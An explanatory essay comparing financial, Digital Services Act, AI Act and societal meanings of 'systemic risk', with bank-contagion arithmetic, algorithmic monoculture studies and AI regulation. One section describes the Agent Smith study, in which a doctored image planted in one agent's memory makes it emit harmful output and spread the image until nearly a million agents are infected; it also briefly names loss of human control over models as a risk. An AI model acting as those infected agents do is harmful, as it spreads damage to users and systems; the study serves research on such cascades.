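# The different meanings of "systemic risk" in AI law and AI safety research

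## The term and the background a reader needs

"Systemic risk" is a term from financial regulation that lawmakers and researchers now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where it has no single meaning. Sources differ, for example, on whether loss of control over AI is a systemic risk. AI companies may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with EU law. The Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must examine (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, instead places loss of control under malfunctions, one of its three categories of risk, and gives effects on the labour market as an example of systemic risk (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

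The Code and the Report mean much the same thing by "loss of control". The Code uses the term for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Report uses it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups behind the relevant part of the Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). The difference therefore lies mostly in the word "systemic", as the Report points out in a footnote on the EU's usage.

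### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers train it by running a very large number of examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs improve, rather than writing its rules by hand. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The legal definition in Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

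Those words describe little that an engineer can measure. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, therefore added a rough test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. However, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times that amount, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold falls inside it.

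Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI slightly differently from the Commission. They include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of its kind to a variety of tasks. The Commission's test seems to exclude it, since it produces neither language nor pictures. Both definitions include the large language models at the centre of the debate.

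A model needs other components to become a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. One model can be part of many systems, including AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little human oversight.

This distinction matters because the AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains. Systems fall into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of the "high-risk" level. "High-risk" is therefore a label for systems, and "systemic risk" is a label for models. A high-risk CV sorter can run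 on a model that has no systemic risk as the Act defines it, and a model with systemic risk can power a low-risk system such as a recipe app. When a company puts its own model into a system it sells, the duties for models apply in addition to the duties for systems, according to recital 97 of the Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

In practice, a model is hard to separate fully from the system around it. Samwald and colleagues confine their part of the Code to models, but they also expect signatories to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it in use, because both change its effects. The European Commission notes that, for agents, a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether officials judge it to have systemic risk.

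The AI Act's duties also depend on a company's role. A provider is a company or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose a laboratory sells access to its model, a software firm builds a CV sorter on it, and a supermarket chain uses the sorter to hire staff. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider" in the Act), and the supermarket chain is the deployer. An applicant who uses a chatbot at home to improve a CV has none of these roles, because that use is personal.

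The Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the laboratory, as the model's provider. The software firm could share such duties if it modified the model heavily enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page distinguishes significant modifications from minor changes for this purpose.

### Training compute and the number 10^25

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which measures speed rather than the total amount of work.

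The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 317 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips, with no loss of efficiency, would need a little under twelve days.

For language models, engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The factor of six is there because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with one billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose.

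Once a general-purpose AI model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on other criteria. Its guidelines use "designation" only for this second route, and providers contest a designation through a different procedure from the one for the compute presumption. A broader definition is useful for comparing laws: designation is any legal step or presumption that puts a firm, platform or model under extra duties. This definition covers both routes.

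Compute appeals to regulators because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate easily. But it measures what goes into a model, while the law is meant to address what the model can do. Recital 111 of the Act says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are more cautious and call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. One reason for caution is that the count excludes the computing a model uses to answer users. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from that computing, and from refinements after the main training run, rather than from larger models alone.

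### Risk, and the words near "systemic"

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report defines it in practically the same way. Article 3(2) does not require anyone to multiply the two quantities, so a regulator could reasonably worry more about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people than about a certain accident that kills ten, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. The definition also lets a law address a risk before anyone has suffered the harm.

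"Systemic" is easy to mix up with "systematic". An error is systematic when it follows a pattern. If one bank's credit-scoring model marks down every applicant from a certain postcode, the error is systematic, but it affects only that bank's customers. Economists also use "systematic risk" as a separate technical term for the part of an investor's risk that comes from the whole market and that spreading money across different assets cannot remove. Share prices can fall together without the financial system breaking down.

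"Large-scale" describes only the size of a harm. If fraudsters use cloned voices to cheat a million unconnected people out of €100 each, the harm is large, but the banks and the telephone network keep working. But if most of a country's banks rely on one credit model, errors in the model affect loans at all of them, and lending stops, then a whole system has failed. A financial regulator would call the risk of such a failure systemic.

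A systematic error can become a systemic one. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a leading language model whose outputs are systematically biased. Because hiring, lending and content moderation all depend on the same model, the bias distorts decisions in all three at once.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish "systemic" from "large-scale". The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes a condition that effects can spread "at scale", and Bengio and colleagues sum up the EU meaning as "risks of large-scale harm". The definitions differ, among other things, in how much they require beyond size.

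### Articles, recitals, guidelines and codes

An EU regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own version. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, are both regulations. A regulation's binding rules are in its numbered articles. The recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, give the lawmakers' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself or override an article.

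Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. *Recital 110*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A harm that matches one of these examples must still meet the conditions in the article to count as a systemic risk.

Guidelines, which set out how the Commission reads the law, have even less force. The Commission acknowledges in its 2025 guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently may have to defend that reading in court.

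The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Where the Code's appendix on systemic risks is in doubt, signatories should read it in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has no legal force and makes no specific policy recommendations, so its writers could define "systemic risk" as they saw fit.

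The legal meaning of "systemic risk" now has financial consequences. The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that month have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year after they began to apply. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

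### Four meanings and their names

Four names keep the meanings of "systemic risk" apart:

- In the financial sense, systemic risk is the chance that a whole connected system breaks down because failures spread or strike together.
- In the DSA sense, it is any of the societal harms listed in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, arising from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
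- In the AI Act sense, it is the risk that Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines: a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models.
- In the societal sense, it is harm that results from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

The Code of Practice uses the AI Act sense, and the International AI Safety Report uses the societal sense. The financial sense is the oldest of the four.

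## Systemic risk in finance and in finance-inspired work on AI

When a bank takes large risks and fails, the losses can reach savers and companies that never dealt with it. In *Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2008) compares the problem to overgrazing on common land. Each bank or fund keeps the profit from its risk-taking while others bear much of the potential loss, so without legal limits none has enough reason to hold back. The financial sense of systemic risk grew out of attempts to describe that danger precisely enough to regulate it.

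### Four definitions

A committee of central bankers under Alexandre Lamfalussy studied netting, an arrangement in which banks add up what they owe one another and pay only the difference. The Bank for International Settlements' *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), usually called the Lamfalussy Report, defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution's failure or shortage of cash, and its resulting inability to pay its debts on time, will lead to the failure or cash shortage of others. The definition does not include harm to the rest of the economy.

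The committee also noticed a trade-off in netting among many banks. Netting could cut the value of payments by 80% or more in some cases, which leaves each bank less exposed to the others, but routing every payment through one central body concentrates the risk in that body. A similar concern now applies to companies that supply one AI model to many banks.

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts, and treat parts moving together as evidence of it. This definition includes crises in which no bank causes another to fail. They found three meanings of the term in the literature. The first is a big shock that hits most of the economy almost at once. The second is a chain reaction in which each failure causes the next. The third is a reassessment, in which one bank's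 trouble makes depositors and lenders worry about similar banks and withdraw their money until they know more. Sound banks can also lose funding in the meantime.

Schwarcz complained that existing definitions of systemic risk differed even on what starts a crisis. One began with any "event", another with a modest economic shock, and another with a default by one market participant. All they shared was a trigger followed by a chain of bad economic consequences. Schwarcz defined systemic risk as the risk that an economic shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, after which capital becomes more expensive or scarcer. This definition covers markets as well as banks because companies increasingly borrow directly from investors. It also requires the damage to reach the people and firms that need to borrow.

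Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients), shows why markets belong in the definition. It lost hundreds of millions of dollars in August 1998, after Russia defaulted on its bonds. The US Federal Reserve feared that the fund's trading partners would all rush to close out hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts, and that some credit markets would stop working for days. It therefore brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. The fund was large and had contracts with many other firms, though it was not a bank.

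Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with a different definition, about "cumulative losses" along a chain of institutions. That definition comes from Kaufman's earlier work, and Schwarcz quotes it as one of the inconsistent definitions he wants to replace.

The EU defined systemic risk in law in *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to oversee the financial system as a whole. The original Article 2(c), as Hacker and colleagues quote it, covered a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy (the part of the economy that produces goods and services). Since a 2019 amendment, it has referred to the real economy of the Union "or of one or more of its Member States". Under the article, every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may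 be systemically important "to some degree".

Article 2(c) does not specify a mechanism. A chain of defaults, a property crash or a cyberattack on a payment system would all qualify, provided that the harm could spread beyond finance. The EU's own financial statute is much looser than the precise financial concept with which critics often contrast the EU's newer digital laws. That concept comes from economists and central bankers.

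### Two ways for three banks to fail

In financial contagion, one bank's failure causes others to fail. For example, three banks, A, B and C, each have capital of 5. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. B has lent 12 to A, and C has lent 12 to B. A then fails for a reason of its own, such as fraud. B recovers half of its loan and loses 6, which is more than its capital, so B fails. C recovers half of its loan to B, also loses 6, and fails too, even though it may have had no dealings with A.

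A lender in such a chain fails when

(1 − r) × L > K

where L is the size of the loan, r is the share of it that the lender recovers, and K is the lender's capital. With a loan of 12 and capital of 5, B fails if it recovers less than about 58%. If it recovered 60%, it would lose 4.8 and survive, barely, and C would lose nothing. Kaufman and Scott make the same point in words: for a chain reaction to continue, losses must exceed capital at every bank along the way.

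Now suppose that none of the banks lends to another, and that each has capital of 5 and holds 100 of the same asset, say bonds backed by mortgages. If the price falls by 6%, each bank loses 6, and all three fail on the same day without any losses spreading between them. This is common exposure. A bank fails when d × H > K, where d is the fall in price, H is the bank's holding and K is its capital, so any fall of more than 5% makes all three fail.

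All three banks fail in both examples, but the remedies differ. Capping loans between banks at 9 would stop the contagion, since B would then lose only 4.5. The cap would not prevent the losses on the mortgage bonds. Extra capital helps in both cases. Differences between the banks' holdings help against common exposure, because C would survive the fall in price if it held something else. But if all three banks spread their money over the same ten assets, each looks safer on its own while all three again share the same exposures.

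Common exposure can also lead to contagion. Suppose the bonds fall by only 4%, so that each bank has capital of 1 left. A panics and sells, which pushes the price down by another two points. B and C each lose 2 more and fail. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, therefore distinguishes common exposures with links between institutions from those without.

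A fault in a shared AI model looks more like the mortgage bonds than like the chain of loans. If ten banks bought the same model to judge the risk of property loans, and the supplier sent out an update that underrated the danger of flooding, all ten would start making the same bad loans in the same week. Each bank would have got the error from the supplier, not from another bank, so a supervisor who mapped every loan between them would find nothing wrong. Supervisors use stress tests to simulate a crisis, and Cecchetti and colleagues argue that the tables of interbank loans in traditional stress tests do not capture a shared model well.

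The comparison is not perfect. Everyone can see the price of a bond fall, whereas a faulty model may go unnoticed until the loans go bad years later. Also, if the supplier goes bankrupt and switches off its service, the disruption spreads along a link from the supplier to its customers. Cecchetti and colleagues call this pattern a hub with spokes and count it as both interconnection and common exposure.

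### What bank failures show about the two mechanisms

Kaufman and Scott found little sign in the American record of one bank's failure setting off a chain of others. They report a simulation by the economist Craig Furfine, who used data on overnight loans between US banks in February and March 1998. Furfine assumed that lenders would lose 40% of what the largest borrower owed them, far more than lenders usually lose. Even at that rate, the borrower's failure would have caused only two to six other banks to fail, which together held less than 1% of all bank assets. With a loss rate of 5%, no other bank would have failed.

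Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected all of its creditors, and congressional staff later calculated what would have happened without that protection. They found that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none would have at 10 cents. The other banks had apparently kept their unprotected lending small relative to their capital.

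Kaufman and Scott conclude that trouble at one bank spills over almost exclusively to banks with similar holdings that face the same shock. They say reassessment is more common than a chain reaction, at least in the short term, and they find little if any evidence that spillovers ruin banks that were previously sound.

Researchers disagree about how much contagion contributed to bank failures in the Great Depression. About 2,000 American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Schwarcz cites work by Gary Richardson that attributes between a third and a half of these failures to contagion and chains of cash shortages. He also cites Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason, who argue that most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses. Kaufman and Scott were also writing five years before the 2008 crisis, and a simulation of known interbank loans cannot include links that nobody has recorded.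 Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of the insurer AIG, which had ties throughout the financial system by 2008. Even its trading partners could not see most of them.

On balance, the banking record suggests that people worried about AI in finance should examine what institutions have in common before examining their debts to each other.

### How AI could destabilise finance

Cecchetti and colleagues sort the sources of financial instability into five groups and ask which features of AI feed each one.

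The first risk is a run. Banks let depositors withdraw cash on demand but put the money into loans that they cannot sell quickly, which works until people begin to doubt it. AI could cause that doubt. If many institutions hold investments that a particular model recommended, news of a flaw in that model could lead them all to sell at once. The authors support this with research finding that people are slower to trust an algorithm than a person, and quicker to abandon it after seeing it make a mistake. They add that a viral deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, could start a run on a bank.

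Common exposure grows when institutions rely on the same few models or the same data. Those models also share a weakness, because they learn from past data, which contains few examples of rare disasters. If every model underestimates the risk of the same disaster, every user takes too much of that risk. The rush to get out may then begin when people learn of the danger, before the disaster happens. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that finance had this problem long before AI. Risk managers read the same textbooks, and four suppliers already have more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems.

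Interconnection increases because thousands of firms come to depend on a handful of AI companies. AI systems that work together across several institutions could also spread a shock from one institution to another. Users could exploit the opacity of AI to hide their dealings, which would recreate the problem of AIG.

Some services have so few suppliers that customers cannot quickly replace one that fails. The paper's example is the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which took down millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (the paper misdates it to 2025). Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. An AI supplier could fail in the same way, or could lose a lawsuit over its training data and have to withdraw its model.

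The last group concerns leverage, or heavy reliance on borrowed money. When prices rise, borrowers look safer and can borrow more, which pushes prices up further. When prices fall, the same loop works in reverse. AI models that react almost instantly and in similar ways would strengthen the loop in both directions. Automated trading has so far caused several flash crashes, including one on 6 May 2010, but prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered.

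The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five groups. Developers, users and supervisors may all be unable to tell what a complex system is doing. The concentration of suppliers and the similarity of models each contribute to four groups. Cecchetti and colleagues mark each combination of feature and source only as present or absent, and they warn that a feature with two marks could be more dangerous than one with four. They call their list speculative and don't estimate how likely any of these possible routes to a crisis is.

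The ESRB's advisers also include loss of control over AI on their map, as a "potential" feature that might create links and exposures that no human can see. They treat it as another factor that could make a financial crisis worse, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice it is a systemic risk in its own right.

### Remedies, and the latest warnings

The proposed remedies mostly adapt tools that supervisors already have. Cecchetti and colleagues would recalculate how much capital and ready cash banks must hold, to allow for faster runs and more frequent cyberattacks. They call this the most pressing task in a shorter policy note. They would also widen the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far, and review the law on insider trading. Central banks might have to lend to more kinds of institution, and faster. Financial products that rely on AI would carry labels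 so that customers know.

Two proposals are less familiar. Under a "skin-in-the-game" rule, AI suppliers would bear part of the loss when their products fail, much as investors expect hedge-fund managers to put their own money into their funds. Under a "level of sophistication" rule, an institution would have to show that it understands the AI it uses. The paper also recommends that supervisors hire specialists and, ideally, build their own AI systems, so that they do not have to rely on what the industry tells them.

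The paper describes existing tools as "likely sufficient" once recalibrated. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the concentration of suppliers and the similarity of models, two of the features it identifies as most important, may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules. The difficulty is partly jurisdictional, because financial authorities supervise banks, while the companies that build the models are not banks and are mostly outside the EU. More capital would help a bank survive a faulty model but would not make the models more varied.

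Cecchetti and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as a law focused on protecting consumers and individuals, and they judge such laws insufficient for most of the sources of systemic risk they identify. The Act contains its own systemic-risk duties, so this judgment from advisers to an EU body suggests that finance and AI law use the term "systemic risk" very differently.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that cross borders, asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) highlights the board's concern about AI agents. Guidance of this kind addresses each institution separately, which is a weakness when the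 risk comes from common exposure, because ten banks can each follow good practice in choosing a model and all choose the same one.

The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, went further at the end of August. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of the risks from the most advanced AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey ranked cyber risk from such AI as the most immediate concern for the global financial system. Bailey asked institutions and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", which describes common exposure without using the term. Bailey treats AI mainly as a tool that helps attackers find weaknesses in software that many firms share, whereas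 the ESRB's advisers worry more about the banks' own models.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Outside finance, researchers have studied common exposure to AI under the name "algorithmic monoculture", which means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms made from the same parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety of crop.

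Suppose that ten lenders each reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and feed it the same information, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is 10%. Among a million creditworthy applicants, about 100,000 would then be rejected by all ten lenders, compared with almost certainly none if the errors were independent.

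Whether or not the lenders share a model, each is equally accurate, and an applicant who tries all ten can expect one wrongful rejection on average. But sharing a model concentrates the wrongful rejections on the same people, and a regulator who audits lenders one by one will not notice. Adding a second model is enough to reduce the chance of ten wrongful rejections from 10% to 1%, if five lenders use each model and the two models err independently.

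Real systems lie between these extremes, and researchers have tried to measure where. In an early attempt, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems erred independently. A ratio of one means sharing does no extra harm, and in the example of the ten lenders the ratio is a billion. On standard algorithmic-fairness datasets, they found that models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. They also tested whether building different applications on one large general model has the same effect, but the results were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task.

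Those tests used models that the researchers had trained themselves. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems, using 11 datasets of text, images and speech. They found that for some people, every system gave wrong results. When one system improved, it mostly improved for people whom another system already served correctly, so the number of people whom every system failed hardly fell.

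*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A bank that switches to a rival supplier to avoid sharing other banks' errors may therefore get much less variety than it expects, and the problem could grow as models improve. However, results on test questions may not carry over to loan applications, and none of these studies shows a financial system failing.

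Whether monoculture is a systemic risk in the financial sense depends on the direction of the correlated error. A person whom all ten lenders reject has suffered a serious injustice, and Toups and colleagues call such a case a "systemic failure", but the lenders carry on lending and the credit market does not break down. If the shared model instead approves people who cannot repay, all ten lenders accumulate the same bad loans. They are then in the same position as the three banks with the mortgage bonds, and the error threatens the financial system.

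Hacker and colleagues propose four levels of systemic risk from AI: a single model in wide use, several models that fail together, AI built into large platforms, and AI built into institutions such as the police. The first two apply the financial idea of common exposure quite directly, while the last two extend it further. In their police example, software learns from biased records and then directs patrols according to that bias. This does real harm because the police force keeps working in the same unfair way, not because it collapses. Hacker and colleagues defend the wider scope by arguing that systemic harm can be collective or irreversible, as well as large and prone to spread. These criteria go well beyond Lamfalussy's chain of unpaid debts, so the evidence from banking cannot support the whole of the new concept.

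### Failures that spread between AI agents

Contagion in the strict sense requires links, and AI agents that send each other messages have them. *Agent Smith* (2024), by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a small model that handles both text and images. In each round the agents paired off at random and chatted, sharing images from their memories. The researchers planted one doctored image in the memory of a single agent. The image made that agent produce harmful output and pass the image on. Almost the entire population became infected, without any further action by the attacker.

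The infection spreads fast because newly infected agents go on to infect others. If agents meet in pairs, each infected agent can infect at most one other per round, so the number of infected agents can at most double each round. At that rate, one infected agent becomes more than a million in twenty rounds. An operator who notices the problem when 1% of the agents are infected may have only seven rounds before all of them are.

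Common exposure also accounted for much of the spread in this experiment. The image passed from agent to agent, as losses pass from bank to bank, but it could infect every agent it reached because they all ran the same model. If the agents had run different models, some would presumably have ignored the image and slowed its spread, much as a bank with enough capital stops a chain of defaults.

The study shows that such a cascade is possible, but not that one is likely. Gu and colleagues designed the image to cause the cascade, the model was modest even for 2024, and real agents do not chat with random strangers and keep every picture they receive. Nothing depended on these agents, either. A comparable failure would be systemic in the financial sense only if the agents were doing something that an economy needs, such as processing payments.

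### Can anyone measure it?

The best argument for the financial sense of "systemic risk" is that investigators can use it to decide what to look for. Contagion requires links, losses and thin capital, all of which can be measured. Furfine could use these quantities in a simulation to estimate how many banks would fail. The estimate was small, which is just as important, because a useful concept of risk has to allow for the finding that there is little risk. Economists have used this approach widely. The European Central Bank (2009) noted a large body of research on contagion among banks, within large payment systems and between financial markets.

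The approach applies at least partly to AI. Researchers can count how many lenders use a given model, measure how often different models make the same mistake, and simulate how a fault would pass between agents. Unlike a definition that only lists serious harms, each of these measurements also suggests a remedy, such as a second supplier, a spare system or a limit on what agents may send each other.

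Critics reply that finance never achieved the precision that outsiders envy. *Where the Risks Lie*, a survey of the field by Benoît, Colliard and colleagues (2017), finds a gap between two kinds of research. One kind studies a single source of risk, using confidential data, and leads to targeted but complicated rules. The other uses market prices to produce an overall score for systemic risk, but no particular theory explains what the score measures. An earlier version of the survey opens by remarking that people often see systemic risk as "hard-to-define-but-you-know-it-when-you-see-it". In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2016), two of the researchers said that no method yet captured all the risk within a system and that the necessary data were not available.

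The economist John Taylor had reached a similar conclusion some years earlier in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*. He asked whether the term was precise enough for officials to identify in advance the firms whose failure would do great damage, and found it as "vague and amorphous" as when Kaufman and Scott wrote about it. Regulators nevertheless went on to designate systemically important banks.

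This objection defeats a strong version of the claim. Finance has no agreed definition of systemic risk or agreed number for it, so nobody should criticise a law on AI for lacking them. But economists who disagree about the total can still agree on the mechanisms, for example that B fails when it loses 6 with capital of 5. *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics* rejects "know it when they see it" as a basis for measurement and notes that several of the competing definitions focus on specific mechanisms. Benoît and colleagues likewise describe studying the sources of risk separately as the approach that has inspired targeted rules.

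For AI, the shortage of data is the more serious obstacle. Furfine could run a simulation because there were records of what American banks owed each other. Cecchetti and colleagues list the extent of AI use in the financial sector among the things authorities still need to find out. Until supervisors know which banks depend on which models, they can describe a common exposure to AI precisely but not know how large it is.

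## Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 imposes some of its heaviest duties because of systemic risks, but it never defines the term and lists harms instead. Hacker and colleagues contrast it with the EU's financial statute and the AI Act, which both define systemic risk.

### The list in Article 34

Article 34(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to the very large online platforms and search engines that meet the user threshold in Article 33. They must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design or functioning of their service "and its related systems", or from the way people use it. Every assessment must cover four groups of risk:

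- the spread of illegal content, which Recital 80 extends to illegal activities such as the sale of counterfeit goods
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

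The recitals explain the third group in much less detail than the others. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among member states about how responsible platforms should be for political speech.

The list is a minimum, because platforms must assess "any" systemic risks, including ones nobody had thought of in 2022. But the law does not explain what makes a risk systemic, which platforms need to know to recognise the unlisted ones.

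Article 34(2) requires platforms to consider how features of their service affect each risk. These features are recommender systems (the programs that choose what each user sees next) and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and the use of data. Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts. If false claims about voting dates spread before an election, the harm belongs to the third group, and the recommender system may be one of the causes.

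The closest thing to a general test is how fast and how widely content spreads. Hacker and colleagues treat the emphasis on "rapid and wide" spread in Recital 80 as the framework for the whole analysis. That may read too much into the recital, which is about illegal content and gives fast, wide spread only as an example of when the risk becomes significant. A feed that slowly makes teenagers unhappier would fail such a test, although it clearly belongs to the fourth group.

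Nothing in the DSA's list of systemic risks requires a system to break down. Mass fraud against unconnected people can therefore be a systemic risk under the DSA, even though it is not systemic in the financial sense. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to deal with the risk of scam adverts.

### Assessment, mitigation and audit

A platform must assess its risks at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider the severity and probability of each risk, which are also the two components of "risk" in the AI Act. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as changing a recommender system, checking advertisers or marking deepfakes. Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the platform's compliance every year at the platform's expense.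 The assessments and audits become public, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the latest batch as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

The case against Meta gives a fair idea of what the Commission expects. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the likelihood or severity of harm from scam adverts, and paid too little attention to specific tactics such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. On mitigation, the Commission objected that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports and that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts posting scam adverts in bulk. It suggested verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta can still reply. If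 the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

### The case for leaving the term undefined

The DSA dates from 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its drafters probably did not have chatbots in mind, but their list of systemic risks covered harms involving a chatbot three years later. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, citing illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being, all of which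 were already on the list (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The EU later used the AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, to ban AI systems for making such images. The ban is one of the Omnibus's two new prohibitions, which have applied only since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

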